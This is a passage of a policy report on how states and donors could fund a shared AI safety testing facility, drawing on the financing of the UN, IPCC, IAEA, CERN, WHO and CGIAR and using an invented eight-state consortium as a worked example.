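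An invented version shows why inequality makes this harder. Two players hold $10 each, two hold $4 each, and the target is $10. A player who expects the group to fail can keep everything and will have half of it left on average. Paying for success therefore makes sense only if it takes less than half of a player's money, which is $5 for a rich player and $2 for a poor one. If everybody pays an equal $2.50, the poor players are better off refusing. If the rich players each pay $3.50 and the poor ones $1.50, all four gain.

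In the experiment, inequality reduced a group's chance of reaching the target, and letting the players communicate greatly raised it. In the groups that succeeded, the rich players tended to signal early that they would give more, and the inequality had mostly disappeared by the end. For the consortium, this suggests that A should announce a large share before the others decide.

The game differs from funding AI testing in two ways. The players knew the total they needed, but nobody knows how much money is enough for AI testing. The players also all faced the same 50% risk, while rich states with their own institutes may think they are safer than poor ones, which would weaken the motive that made the rich players generous.

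### Who pays for the climate panel

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) publishes reports that any government can use, and its 195 members choose whether to pay into its trust fund. The budget document IPCC (2025) lists every cash contribution since 1989 in Swiss francs, which are worth somewhat more than dollars. In 2024, 26 member states paid. Total income was CHF 5.29 million, of which the United States gave 27% and the five largest payers (the United States, France, Norway, Germany and Japan) together gave 59%.

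By June 2025, 62 countries had paid the IPCC at least once, and the other 133 members, or 68%, had never paid. The Lowy Institute's *An IPCC funding crisis threatens the Asia-Pacific* (2026) puts the figure above 80%, which the IPCC's own list does not support.

America's large share fits Olson and Zeckhauser's prediction, but many other countries' contributions do not. Norway gave CHF 527,000 in 2024, more than Germany or Britain. China, the world's second-largest economy, gave CHF 18,000, and India and Brazil have never paid into the fund. Some governments also contribute outside the fund. China is among a dozen that support the panel's technical units, and Japan gave almost CHF 1 million in 2024 through a separate account. Even so, a state's size is a much better guide to whether it could pay for the fund than to whether it will.

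Other states have made up the difference only once in the two times the IPCC's largest payer stopped contributing. When the United States paid nothing in 2017, Norway raised its contribution nearly eightfold and Sweden almost fivefold. The accounts show income of CHF 4.6 million that year, against 4.4 million in 2016, though the true recovery was a little smaller because they count some promises of later payments as immediate income. When the United States stopped paying again in 2025, others did not make up the loss. According to IPCC (2026), a fundraising paper, the panel received CHF 3.8 million that year and spent 6.9 million. The secretariat expects spending of CHF 7.6 million to 9.8 million a year if the panel makes no cuts, which would exhaust the reserves by the end of 2028 if contributions stay at the 2025 level.

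At the IPCC's meeting in Bangkok in March 2026, South Korea promised to double its contribution and Sweden to raise its own by 150%, according to Templeton and Wilkins (2026), in *Summary of the 64th Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*. Based on their recent payments, the two increases total about CHF 250,000, less than a fifth of what the United States gave in 2024. The Netherlands, which paid nothing into the fund in 2023 or 2024 but helps to finance a technical unit, suggested using the UN's scale of contributions as a guide. Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch* put the panel's annual operating budget at about $9 million. A handful of rich governments could easily cover that, but they have let the panel draw down its savings.

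Non-payers can also stop the panel from spending what others gave. The members approve the budget by consensus, and some objected to proposals that they thought favoured a particular timetable for the next reports. Talks in Addis Ababa in October ended without a budget for 2027. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that the members agreed on a partial one in early December, which the chair, Jim Skea, called a "severe compromise". A Chilean delegate, Fabrice Lambert, said that without an agreed budget the secretariat is not allowed to use even the money it already has. If a testing facility copied these rules, any member that paid nothing could block its spending.

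### Why some small states pay

Some of the IPCC's smallest contributors are also among its most regular. Trinidad and Tobago has paid around CHF 9,000 a year since 2019, half of what China gave in 2024, although China's economy is several hundred times larger. Mauritius paid between CHF 2,200 and 3,100 in nearly every year from 2010 to 2023. These payments make no difference to what the panel can publish, so free-riding theory cannot explain why these states make them.

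Olson and Zeckhauser offer a partial explanation. Contributions to the UN also buy a state private benefits, such as standing and membership rights, and when the total bill is small, a small country can buy prestige cheaply. Need is another likely motive. The Lowy Institute points out that Japan, Australia and the United States can produce their own climate assessments, while poorer countries depend on the IPCC both for assessments and for their scientists' chance to work on them. Much of the IPCC trust fund pays for poorer countries' representatives to attend meetings, so these countries are the first to lose when it shrinks.

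The strongest private benefit of a testing facility may be a test in a country's own language. In the example budget, each language costs $250,000 a year. Under a joint obligation based on GDP, F pays $250,000, G pays $100,000 and H pays $50,000. If these three states value the tests at cost, each state's own test set is worth at least what it pays. The facility can withhold the language tests from a state that doesn't pay, though people there would then be using systems that nobody had tested in their language. B, C and D pay $2 million to $4 million each and cannot recover that from a test set. The facility should plan mainly for these three states to refuse, because they are rich enough to matter to the budget but too small to pay for it alone.

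## Setting compulsory membership shares

B, C and D are the states most likely to stay out, and on a GDP split they would owe $9 million of the $20 million. Assessed contributions address this by making payment a condition of membership. Members then negotiate a formula every few years instead of arguing every year about how much each state volunteers. The UN funds its core budget this way.

### The UN's formula, step by step

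The UN General Assembly set the current shares for 2025 to 2027 in its resolution *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024). The resolution starts from the principle that members should pay broadly according to their capacity. The calculation runs roughly as follows.

1. **Base.** The UN's statisticians take each state's gross national income, convert it to dollars at market exchange rates, and average it over three years and over six. The average of the two results softens the effect of one unusually good or bad year. If market rates would badly distort a state's income, they use adjusted rates.
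2. **Debt.** They subtract part of the foreign debt of poorer states.
3. **Low-income discount.** A state whose income per head is below the average for all members gets a discount of up to 80%.
4. **Floor.** No state pays less than 0.001% of the budget.
5. **Cap for the poorest.** No state on the UN's list of least developed countries pays more than 0.01%.
6. **Ceiling.** No state pays more than 22%.

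Whenever a discount or a cap lets some members pay less, the others make up the difference in proportion to their own shares.

The low-income discount grows as a state's income per head falls further below the average. If T is the average income per head and y is the state's own, the formula leaves out 0.8 × (T − y)/T of the state's income. For example, if T were $12,000, a state at $9,000 would be 25% below the average and get a 20% discount, while a state at $3,000 would be 75% below and get a 60% discount.

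The discount makes a large difference to India, which pays 1.106% while Britain pays 3.991%, though their economies were about the same size in the years that the scale draws on. The cap for the poorest states works more like a flat fee. Bangladesh and Nepal both pay 0.01%, or about $345,000 each on the 2026 budget of $3.45 billion, though Bangladesh's economy is roughly ten times as large. Another 28 states pay the floor of about $34,500 each, which adds up to less than $1 million. The United States pays 22% and China 20.004%, together about 42% of the budget.

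### Borrowing the scale

Smaller bodies often copy the UN's shares to avoid negotiating their own. Because their membership differs from the UN's, the copied percentages do not add up to 100, so these bodies multiply the rates by a coefficient to correct the total. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons, uses this method. Its *Scale of Assessment of Member States’ Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) sets the largest payer's share at 25%, keeps the 21 members at the minimum rate on 0.001%, and multiplies every other member's UN rate by 0.962.

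The coefficient can push a state's share past the ceiling. UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, found that its coefficient would have raised one member's share above 22%, so it applied the UN ceiling. That member is almost certainly China, since the United States does not belong to UNIDO.

The UN scale would suit the Network badly. Nine of the Network's ten members have UN rates, which add up to 44.2%, and the EU has none. If the nine rates were scaled up to 100% on a $20 million budget, the United States would owe about $9.9 million, Japan $3.1 million, Singapore $217,000 and Kenya less than $17,000. The United States would supply about half the money, as State A does in the example.

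### CERN charges closer to plain income

CERN bases its scale on net national income, which is national income minus wear on buildings and machines. Under rules adopted in 2009 to keep shares steadier, its 2018 scale used average income for 2013 to 2015. The same rules moved approval of the shares from December to June. The UN General Assembly, by contrast, adopted its present scale on 24 December 2024, a week before it took effect. CERN revised its rules again in December 2025. Its 2026 scale divides CHF 1.23 billion among 25 members, with Germany paying 20.4%, Britain 15.1% and France 13.0%.

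Poorer members get less relief at CERN than at the UN. Serbia's share of CERN's budget is 1.6% of Germany's, but its UN rate is 0.7% of Germany's. The UN's discounts probably explain most of that gap, and different base years some of the rest. Each member also pays more when there are fewer members to share the budget. Estonia pays CERN CHF 2.07 million a year, while its share of the UN budget is about $1.55 million, even though that budget is more than twice as large.

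CERN also offers a cheaper associate membership. Among the associate members, India pays CHF 18.9 million, while Croatia and Lithuania each pay exactly CHF 1 million, apparently the minimum. A testing facility could offer a similar option to states that want training and detailed reports but will not accept a full share.

### Cheaper inspections for poorer states

The IAEA gave its poorer members relief on only one part of its budget, the cost of inspections. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, required every state without nuclear weapons to accept inspections, and most of these states were poor. *Navigating the IAEA Budget Process* (Mayhew and Kirsten, 2023) explains that members agreed in 1971 to shield the poorer ones from part of the cost. The other members paid extra for inspections, and everyone paid the ordinary rate for the rest of the budget.

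Poorer states could make the same case about AI. They did not build the leading models, and much of the cost of testing them comes from dangers that foreign companies create. A facility could therefore charge these states a smaller share of the cost of testing those models, but give no discount on administration.

Ending the discount has taken much longer than granting it. The IAEA began to phase it out in 2006, over 7, 12, 17 or 25 years depending on income per head. The longest period should end in 2032, 61 years after the original decision. The agency still describes 122 of its 180 members as shielded in the 2026 scale, but only the least developed group pays a reduced rate, 88% of normal. Inspections cost about €172 million a year and none of these states pays more than about 0.01% of that, so the discount saves each of them at most about €2,000 a year. A fixed list of beneficiaries goes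 out of date as countries grow richer. The UN's sliding formula avoids this because a country that passes the average loses the discount at the next revision.

### The example consortium's shares

These figures are invented, as before. If every member pays the same $2.5 million fee, H gives up 200 times as large a share of its GDP as A does. Basing shares purely on GDP solves that problem but leaves the facility dependent on A for half its money.

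A 25% ceiling means that nobody pays more than $5 million. The members have to apply it repeatedly:

- A owes $10 million on GDP, so the ceiling cuts its bill to $5 million and leaves $15 million for the other seven.
- Divided by GDP, that $15 million gives B a bill of $6 million. B also stops at $5 million, which leaves $10 million for six states.
- C's share of that $10 million is exactly $5 million. The remaining five states divide the last $5 million.

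The table shows the results in millions of dollars. In the last column, the UN's discount formula counts only half the GDP of F, G and H because their incomes per head are 37.5% of the average.

| State | Equal fees | GDP shares | 25% ceiling | Ceiling and low-income discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 2.5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 2.5 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 2.5 | 2 | 3.33 | 3.57 |
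| E | 2.5 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.07 |
| F | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.417 | 0.223 |
| G | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.167 | 0.089 |
| H | 2.5 | 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.045 |

The ceiling halves the damage that A can do by not paying. It also shifts $5 million in costs from A to the other states. B, C and D, the states most likely to refuse, pay $4.33 million of that. The small states' bills also rise by two-thirds, though the sums are small.

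The discount adds slightly to the burden on the middle states, D and E. They pay for all the relief that F, G and H receive, because A, B and C are already at the ceiling. The UN's separate scale for peacekeeping avoids this. According to the United Nations, the least developed states pay 10% of their ordinary rate on that scale, and the five permanent members of the Security Council cover the discounts. If A covered the consortium's discounts in the same way, it would pay $5.33 million, a little over the ceiling, and D and E would pay what they paid before the discount.

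The right ceiling depends on how useful the testing is. Suppose again that each state's benefit is proportional to its GDP. With no ceiling, every state gains as long as each dollar of testing produces more than $1 of benefit. A lower ceiling raises that threshold for every state whose share it does not cap.

| Ceiling | A pays ($m) | D pays ($m) | H pays ($m) | Benefit per dollar at which H breaks even |
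|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 2 | 0.05 | $1.00 |
| 40% | 8 | 2.4 | 0.06 | $1.20 |
| 30% | 6 | 2.8 | 0.07 | $1.40 |
| 25% | 5 | 3.33 | 0.083 | $1.67 |
| 22% | 4.4 | 4.4 | 0.12 | $2.40 |

In the lower-return case considered earlier, each dollar produced $1.80. A 25% ceiling then leaves C, D and the small states with a gain of only 8% on what they pay. Under the UN's 22% ceiling, D and all four smaller states would lose money by joining. A ceiling that works among 193 states can be much too low for eight, because far fewer members share the rest of the budget. If the members doubt that testing is worth much more than it costs, a ceiling of 30% or 40% is safer, and A would still supply less than half the budget.

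The consortium cannot copy the UN's floor either, because 0.001% of $20 million is $200, which may be less than the cost of sending the invoice. The members could instead set the floor as a fixed dollar amount. A floor of $50,000 would change nothing in the 25% column, where H already pays more.

### Measures other than income

Some organisations charge members by how much they stand to gain. Curl gives the examples of the International Maritime Organization, which uses the tonnage of each state's merchant fleet, and the World Trade Organization, which uses each state's share of trade among the members. Curl recommends that an AI organisation also choose a measure that fits its work, which should make the fees easier for governments to defend at home.

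There is no obvious measure for setting shares of the cost of AI testing. The number of people who use AI would be a reasonable proxy for benefit, but nobody publishes comparable figures for every country, and the UN Assembly requires "reliable, verifiable and comparable data" for its own scale. Data on computing capacity are partly secret. Charging by the number of tests a state requests would discourage poor states from asking for any.

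Basing shares on languages would be simple but unfair. If half the total cost were split in proportion to GDP and the other half equally among the eight states, because each needs tests in its own language, H would owe $1.275 million. That is $255 for every $1 million of its GDP, compared with $10 if GDP alone set the shares. An advantage of using income is that every finance ministry already reports it.

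### How the UN ran out of cash

A formula sets what members owe but does not make them pay, and in 2026 the UN nearly ran out of money to pay its staff. The United States paid nothing in 2025, according to The Pioneer's *US to pay $850 million of $5 billion owed to United Nations* (2026), an Associated Press story. The UN ended 2025 with a record $1.6 billion in unpaid contributions to its regular budget, more than 40% of a year's spending. In January 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres warned of "imminent financial collapse".

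The United States paid $160 million in February. By 30 April, with the new year's bills outstanding, unpaid contributions had reached about $2.8 billion, according to a United Nations account of a budget committee meeting. In early July the UN's finance chief, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said, "We don't have cash beyond August". The Hitavada's *‘UN risks going broke by Aug end’* (2026) reported that 119 of 193 members had paid. China still owed about $430 million for the year, so its late payment was making the shortage worse, even though it intended to pay.

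An old accounting rule also made it worse. The UN had to credit unspent budget against members' future bills, even when the money was unspent only because it had never arrived. Suppose D fails to pay its $3.33 million and the consortium's facility spends only $16.67 million. Under the old UN rule, the facility would credit the "unspent" $3.33 million to its members. The next year it would collect only $16.67 million even if everyone paid the new bill, unless D also settled its old debt. On 30 June the General Assembly suspended the rule for four years, and the UN now returns unspent money only when it has the cash, according to Global Issues' *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* (2026).

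In September the United States paid $725 million towards the regular budget and $102 million for peacekeeping. In October an Indian diplomat, Surendra Adhana, told the budget committee that unpaid regular contributions had fallen from $1.87 billion to $1.46 billion in a year, and that one state owed over 90% of the total. The United States still owed more than $4 billion including peacekeeping, according to The New Indian Express' *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026* (2026).

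The UN has responded mainly by cutting its budget. The 2026 budget is $270 million smaller than the 2025 budget, according to IISD, a sustainable-development institute. Guterres has proposed a further cut of 1.2% for 2027. He told members that efficiency gains would not solve the cash crisis without timely payment, according to Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026).

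A state can end the obligation altogether by leaving the organisation. The United States gave the World Health Organization notice in January 2025 and left a year later, and it has announced that it will leave UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, at the end of 2026. A testing consortium could not prevent A from leaving, and would need reserves to survive its departure.

A member can do serious harm by paying late, even if it never leaves. The consortium spends about $1.67 million a month. If A, B and C all waited until October to pay bills due in January, the other five states' $5 million would run out at the end of March. The ceiling limits the harm from one late payer, but it barely helps if all three pay late, because together they would still owe $15 million of the budget, compared with $17 million on GDP shares.

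### What happens to a state that does not pay

The UN's main penalty for late payment, set out in Article 19 of its Charter, is that a member loses its vote in the General Assembly once its arrears reach the amount it owed for the previous two full years. The Assembly can excuse a state that cannot pay for reasons beyond its control. Lebanon lost its vote in 2023, as Curl notes. The IAEA can suspend the vote of a state more than two years behind on its payments. Even so, members owed its regular budget €81 million at the end of 2021, about a fifth of a year's budget, according to Mayhew and Kirsten.

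The American payment in September suggests that even the largest member will pay to keep its vote, but only the minimum. KSL's *US plans $725 million payment towards its large UN debt*, a Reuters story from August, put the payment at less than 20% of the debt and reported experts' warnings that Washington would have to pay more to keep its vote in January. After the money arrived, the UN spokesman Farhan Haq said that the United States still owed $1.312 billion to the regular budget but no longer risked losing its vote under Article 19 in 2027, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). Because the threshold is two years of arrears, a member can stay almost two years behind indefinitely and still vote.

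In the consortium, the same rule would let A, B and C each owe nearly $10 million before losing anything. One such debt equals six months of the facility's spending. Penalties that start early and grow would work better. For example, a state could lose its place in the queue for tests when its payment is three months late, its training places at six months, and its vote after a year. It would still receive warnings of serious danger, for the same reasons that non-members would.

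International bodies already withhold services in this way. Curl notes that the International Telecommunication Union pauses technical assistance to members that do not pay. Since 1997 the IAEA has considered a state's payment record when it allocates money for technical projects, although these payments are voluntary and measured against a target.

A state in financial difficulty needs a payment plan. During its debt crisis in 2011, Greece could not afford both its domestic research institutes and its CERN membership. CERN agreed to a plan that temporarily suspended Greece's fees and kept it as a member. Averaging income may have added to the problem. If the 2011 scale had the same time lag as the 2018 scale, it based Greece's fees on its income from 2006 to 2008, before the crisis.

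The UN Assembly also encourages states in arrears to propose multi-year payment plans. Leniency towards a small member would cost the consortium little, since suspending F's contribution for a year would take 2% from the budget, compared with 25% for B's. The agreement could allow suspension only for members below a set income per head, and only while they keep to an agreed plan, so that B could not use the rule to delay a bill it could afford.

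### A customs levy to pay the dues

Many payments are late because dues compete with schools and hospitals in the national budget every year. To avoid this, African Union leaders agreed in 2016 that each member would charge 0.2% on eligible imports from outside the continent and use the money to pay its dues. By about 2020, some 17 of the 55 members had taken steps to apply the levy. A levy on imports from only some countries is hard to reconcile with trade rules that require equal treatment, and finance ministries rarely like to reserve a tax for a single purpose.

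An import levy would raise far more than testing needs. If H's imports were worth $2.5 billion a year, a 0.2% levy would raise $5 million, 60 times its dues of $83,000. H could more easily set aside a fixed share of its existing customs revenue, which would protect the payment in the same way without a new tax. Franczak and Abrar (2026), in *Moving from Crisis Management to Resource Mobilization in the UN80 Process*, examine levies as a possible supplement to UN dues, alongside pooled funds, bonds and services that earn money.

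### Whether compulsion is worth the trouble

The best argument for assessments is that they bring in steadier money than gifts. The IAEA's regular budget rose every year from 2014 to 2023, from €342 million to €416 million. The climate panel, which relies on gifts, lost more than a quarter of its income in one year when the United States stopped contributing in 2025. Testing needs steady money more than most work because specialists will not move to a new city for a contract that depends on next year's pledges.

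The IAEA also shows the drawback of this stability. Since the 1980s, members have pressed for budgets that rise no faster than inflation, and recently the budget has not kept up even with that. For 2023 the agency asked for an 11.6% increase to cover rising prices and received 6.6%. As its workload grew, it turned to voluntary contributions, and by 2024 the regular budget made up only 57% of the funds it expected. APLN's *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* describes governments that insisted on a flat budget regardless of the real costs and then paid separately for the programmes they considered vital.

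Testing costs would probably outgrow a flat budget. If the computing bill doubled, the consortium's total budget would rise to $25 million and each member would owe a quarter more. D would owe another $830,000. If the budget needed unanimous consent, any one member could block the increase. The members could agree in advance to tie the budget to an index of computing prices and staff pay, so that ordinary cost increases take effect without a vote and only new kinds of testing need one.

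Assessments are also harder to steer than gifts, because a member cannot attach its dues to one project, though it can still withhold the whole sum. The Trump administration demanded sweeping reforms in return for continued support, and some Republicans in Congress objected that even the September payment did not do enough to address their complaints about the UN. The UN Assembly urges members to pay "without imposing conditions", but it cannot enforce the request. A could likewise set conditions on its dues to the testing facility. Its $5 million equals the salaries of about 28 of the 50 staff, so threatening to withhold it would be a powerful way to discourage an unwelcome test.

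Resentment also comes more from losing control over the money than from the amount. Curl observes that governments dislike recurring expenses they cannot direct. State A's $5 million is 0.0005% of its GDP, which its finance ministry would hardly notice, but its legislature might still object to a foreign body that can bill the state every year.

Compulsory shares are also slow to set up, because a binding duty to pay normally requires a treaty, which each parliament has to approve before voting the money. AI testers cannot wait years, because companies release new models every few weeks. The eight states could first sign an interim agreement and pay the same shares voluntarily while their parliaments consider the treaty. Until then, a missed payment would break a promise but create no legal debt, so the facility would be wise to hire on short contracts until A, B, C and D had all ratified.

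## Taking donor money without handing over control

Gifts can arrive long before eight parliaments have ratified a treaty. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic grant-maker backed by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, pays most of its early "speculation grants" within a month of approving them, while a full grant round takes six to eight months. Some states and foundations that would never accept a yearly bill will also make a gift. But donors could end up deciding what the facility does.

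### How a donor trust fund works

A trust fund separates giving the money, holding it and deciding how to spend it. It usually works like this:

1. A donor makes a pledge, a promise to give a certain sum, often in yearly instalments. Most pledges are political promises, though some bind the donor in law.
2. The trustee, often a development bank, receives the instalments, keeps the accounts and pays out on the board's instructions. It does not choose the projects.
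3. The board decides what to pay for, often after a panel of independent experts has reviewed the proposals. Donors normally have seats on the board, and recipients sometimes do.
4. A donor may earmark its money, loosely (for any test of cyberattack skills) or tightly (for one model, in one language, by June).
5. The institution that does the work adds an overhead charge, a percentage that covers payroll, accounting, rent and other costs that no single project causes.
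6. Every few years the fund holds a replenishment round, at which donors pledge money for the next period.

If the overhead charge is too low, the members' dues subsidise the donors' projects. Suppose a donor gives the example consortium $2 million and allows a 7% charge on top of the project's costs. The project gets about $1.87 million and the charge brings in about $130,000. If administration comes to 15% of the project's costs, or about $280,000, the members pay the missing $150,000, which is most of one average salary at the facility.

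A trustee can also shut down. The Meridian Institute, an outside administrator, used to run the AI Safety Fund, which pays for independent research and testing. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the fund directly since then. The Forum is an industry body of leading AI developers, so a group representing some of the donors now holds the money. A trust agreement can avoid this by naming a replacement trustee.

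The founders must also decide whether larger donors get more votes. Votes in the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund depend largely on financial contributions. *The Global Democratic Deficit* (2026) reports that around 70% of the two institutions' money goes to countries aligned with the G7, a group of seven large, rich democracies. It reports no such pattern at the UN. Lenders also consider who can repay, so this does not prove that the votes caused the pattern. But it is a reason to be wary of weighting votes by money in a body whose findings must be credible to everyone.

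### How donors gain control without asking for it

Donor capture is a funder's power to steer an institution's work outside its formal decision rules. It can develop without a threat or a secret deal. Suppose the consortium's members freeze their dues at $20 million while costs rise by 5% a year. After five years the original programme costs $25.5 million, and dues pay for only 78% of it. Meanwhile, a foundation and two governments have begun to give $8 million a year for cyberattack tests. The facility looks healthier because its total income is now $28 million, 40% more than at the start. But the members' board controls only the work that dues pay for, which is about a fifth less than when the facility opened.

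Managers can then hire only where the budget is growing, so the new posts are in cyber testing, and most are temporary because the gifts are. The same has happened on a large scale in the UN system. Daugirdas, a law professor at the University of Michigan, cites in *Funding Global Governance* (2021) a UN inspection that found around 45% of the system's personnel working on non-staff contracts. At the World Health Organization (WHO), which relies heavily on gifts, such workers made up more than half of the workforce. Andrés Muñoz Mosquera, a NATO legal adviser, argues that temporary employees may stay loyal to an organisation's goals but not to the organisation itself. Daugirdas infers that they are less likely to object to a harmful condition on a gift, especially if the harm will appear only years later.

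In the end, the formal priorities no longer determine which tests are run. The consortium's board may still rank fraud tests in State F's language first, but if no donor wants them and the dues no longer cover them, nobody runs them. Separate donors' choices then determine the facility's actual programme. In 2013, Devi Sridhar and Ngaire Woods, who study global health and governance, named this pattern "Trojan multilateralism", in which donors pursue their own goals inside an institution that appears to act for all its members.

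*The institutional design of funding rules at international organizations* (2017) traces a similar shift across the UN system, from mandatory contributions to voluntary money that individual donors earmark.

### The World Health Organization

WHO is the best-documented case, and its history roughly follows the sequence above. Its members froze the regular budget in the early 1980s. By 1986–87 voluntary money made up about 45% of the total, and by the early 1990s it was more than half, according to a 2006 history by Theodore Brown, Marcos Cueto and Elizabeth Fee. In *Financing the World Health Organization* (2019), Daugirdas and Burci put the voluntary share at more than 80%, most of it earmarked, and reported that almost half of WHO's funds came from non-state donors such as foundations. In 2024, Curl put the voluntary share at over 75%.

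Until 2013, WHO's members did not vote on most of this money. The World Health Assembly, in which every member has a seat, approved only the part of the budget funded by dues. Margaret Chan, then WHO's director-general, warned that gifts shaped the agenda "beyond the control of Member States" and let "resources drive priorities". From 2013 the Assembly approved the whole budget and set a ceiling on voluntary money in each of six areas of work. It also gave the director-general more freedom to spend dues on programmes that donors neglected.

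The reform could keep donors from overfunding popular programmes but couldn't make them fund the others. WHO had tried to persuade them since about 2004, when it created a category of gifts that the director-general could spend freely. In 2016–17 these made up only 4% of voluntary contributions. If voluntary money was at least 80% of the total, dues and unrestricted gifts together came to less than a quarter of WHO's funds. The secretariat has since settled for asking donors to loosen their earmarks.

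In 2022 the members agreed to a larger change, raising dues in steps until they equal half of the 2022–23 base budget, by 2030–31 at the latest. Dues had been only 16% of the approved programme budget for 2020–21. The Assembly approved a 20% rise in 2023 and another in 2025, which together raise the rates by 44%, but the original target requires dues to more than double. The United States, whose share of dues was about 22%, has since left. Higher dues reduce donors' influence but expose WHO more to the loss of a big member. The consortium would face the same trade-off, since A, B and C pay three-quarters of its dues.

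It is harder to show that the gifts changed what WHO says and does. Daugirdas finds that WHO largely avoids criticising its members in public. A striking exception came in 2003, when its director-general, Gro Harlem Brundtland, mildly rebuked China over the SARS outbreak. Rules that the members revised in 2005 require the director-general to report on how well states prepare for outbreaks, but the reports don't name the states that fall short. Fear of losing money may help explain this, but so may WHO's need for governments to let its experts in, which would remain even if dues paid for everything.

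Gifts do not always stop an institution from speaking out. The UN's human rights office got 63% of its $179 million budget in 2019 from voluntary contributions, and earmarking is common there. Yet it often criticises member states, because criticism is a central part of its job.

The clearest evidence of donor pressure comes from 2016, when Saudi Arabia threatened to cut its funding for UN relief and counterterrorism programmes after the UN listed the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen among the forces that gravely harm children. Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon removed the coalition from the list and told reporters that millions of other children would have suffered if countries had stopped funding UN programmes. Ban had only months left in office, so a leader who needed the donor's goodwill for longer might have given way without admitting it. A testing facility would face similar pressure if a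 donor government threatened to withdraw its gift unless the testers dropped a report on the country's most successful AI company.

### CGIAR's pooled and earmarked channels

CGIAR, founded in 1971, is a network of international agricultural research centres that breeds better crops and studies farming in poorer countries. It is more like a testing facility than WHO is, because it produces research that anyone can use and depends on scientists whose careers are hard to interrupt.

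A World Bank evaluation, *The CGIAR at 31* (2004), found that restricted money had grown from 36% of the network's funding in 1992 to 57% in 2002. The evaluators concluded that donors rather than scientists were now setting its direction, and that the centres were moving from research of worldwide value towards services for particular countries. Spending on research to raise harvests had also fallen.

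CGIAR responded in 2010 with a common fund, with the World Bank as trustee. Donors choose among three channels, which CGIAR calls windows. The first supports the whole research portfolio, the second a programme that the donor chooses, and the third a particular centre. Donors could also continue to pay centres directly, outside the fund. Donors that wanted control could therefore keep it, and much of the money stayed in the earmarked channels. In a later reform, CGIAR again tried to shift funding into the pool.

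A pooled fund for AI testing would do little to limit donors' control if they could make tightly earmarked gifts on the same terms. The consortium could charge a higher overhead on earmarked gifts, or accept them only from donors that also give to the pool. Either rule would drive some donors away.

### Does earmarking make the work worse?

*Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations* (2023), by Mirko Heinzel, Ben Cormier and Bernhard Reinsberg, is the largest study of how earmarked funding affects results. It examined 7,571 projects that the World Bank and four other development institutions approved between 1990 and 2020, and found that earmarked funding lowered both performance and cost-effectiveness. It attributes this to the extra reporting that donors demand, which uses up staff time. Because donors may pick harder projects, the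 study also used instrumental variables, a statistical method that tries to isolate the effect of the earmarks.

Curl describes the same burden more generally as the time employees spend raising money, looking after donors and reporting to them. But AI testers already have to record their methods and results in detail, so reporting to a donor might add less work for them than for the manager of a development project such as a rural road.

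Some donors earmark aid for reasons other than control. In an earlier study cited by Daugirdas, Vera Eichenauer and Reinsberg reviewed donors' motives and concluded that earmarked aid "serves many purposes". A donor may think one project more effective than another, or find it easier to defend before a parliament. Mitch McConnell, a US senator who had polio as a child, supported WHO's campaign against polio for partly personal reasons. He might not have fought as hard for WHO's general budget.

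### What donors add

Donors provide money that dues probably would not. Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, announced a $1 billion gift to the UN in 1997, which no formula for dues could have collected from him. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002. Some of that money would have reached poor countries by other routes, though nobody knows how much. But members of a health treaty would almost certainly not have agreed to dues on that scale.

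Donors also bring scrutiny. The Global Fund ties payments to agreed targets, has independent experts review proposals, and employs an inspector general. A programme funded from an assessed budget can run for years without anyone asking what it achieved. For AI testing, however, good targets are hard to choose. Paying per completed test would encourage the facility to run many quick tests and few difficult ones, and a target for the number of dangers found would reward alarming reports.

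Another argument for donor money is that poorer states may not join without it. Smyth and Triponel (2013), in *Funding global health*, argue that a proposed global health convention would need a financing facility to gain wide acceptance among low-income countries, because treaty duties cost money to fulfil. The consortium's discount helps F, G and H join, but it does not pay for a secure room or a trained official at home.

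In AI, donors have moved faster than states acting together. The UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, foundations and companies, to pay for research on making AI follow human intentions. The total had reached £27 million by the time it named its first 60 recipients. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises business founders on giving, has made three grants to fill gaps in governments' AI testing, but warns that Britain's institute could be dismantled quickly. Donors also start new institutions. AVERI, a non-profit that wants independent audits of leading AI companies, had raised $7.5 million of a $13 million goal when it launched in January 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*).

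### The UN's plan for a Global Fund for AI

Governments have discussed a much larger fund at the UN. An advisory body on AI recommended one in September 2024, and that month the member states asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, for voluntary financing options. He answered in July 2025 with *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (United Nations, 2025).

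Guterres proposed a Global Fund for AI with a first commitment of $1 billion to $3 billion. Over two to four years, it would help the countries with the least AI capacity acquire a minimum of computing power, data, models and skills, and a national strategy. In 2024, 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy, compared with 59% of all UN members. African states had announced a $60 billion fund of their own, but even if it covered the whole continent, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might receive nothing.

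An administrative agent would run the fund. Donors, UN bodies and representatives of the recipients would sit on its steering committee, independent panels would judge proposals, and smaller donors and civil society would advise. Guterres wanted contributions and decisions to be public, but the plan says financial reports would give overall spending "in the aggregate". Unless the fund also published each donor's conditions, outsiders could not tell whether a few donors were choosing the projects.

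The plan concerns the ability to use and govern AI. Safety testing is not one of its main purposes, but a testing facility could use parts of it.

| Option | Where the money comes from | Fit with shared testing |
|---|---|---|
| Global Fund for AI | gifts from governments and foundations | could train testers and buy computing, but the fund would be temporary |
| Share of digital transactions | technology platforms donate 0.01–0.05% of the value | could last, but the donors have an interest in the results |
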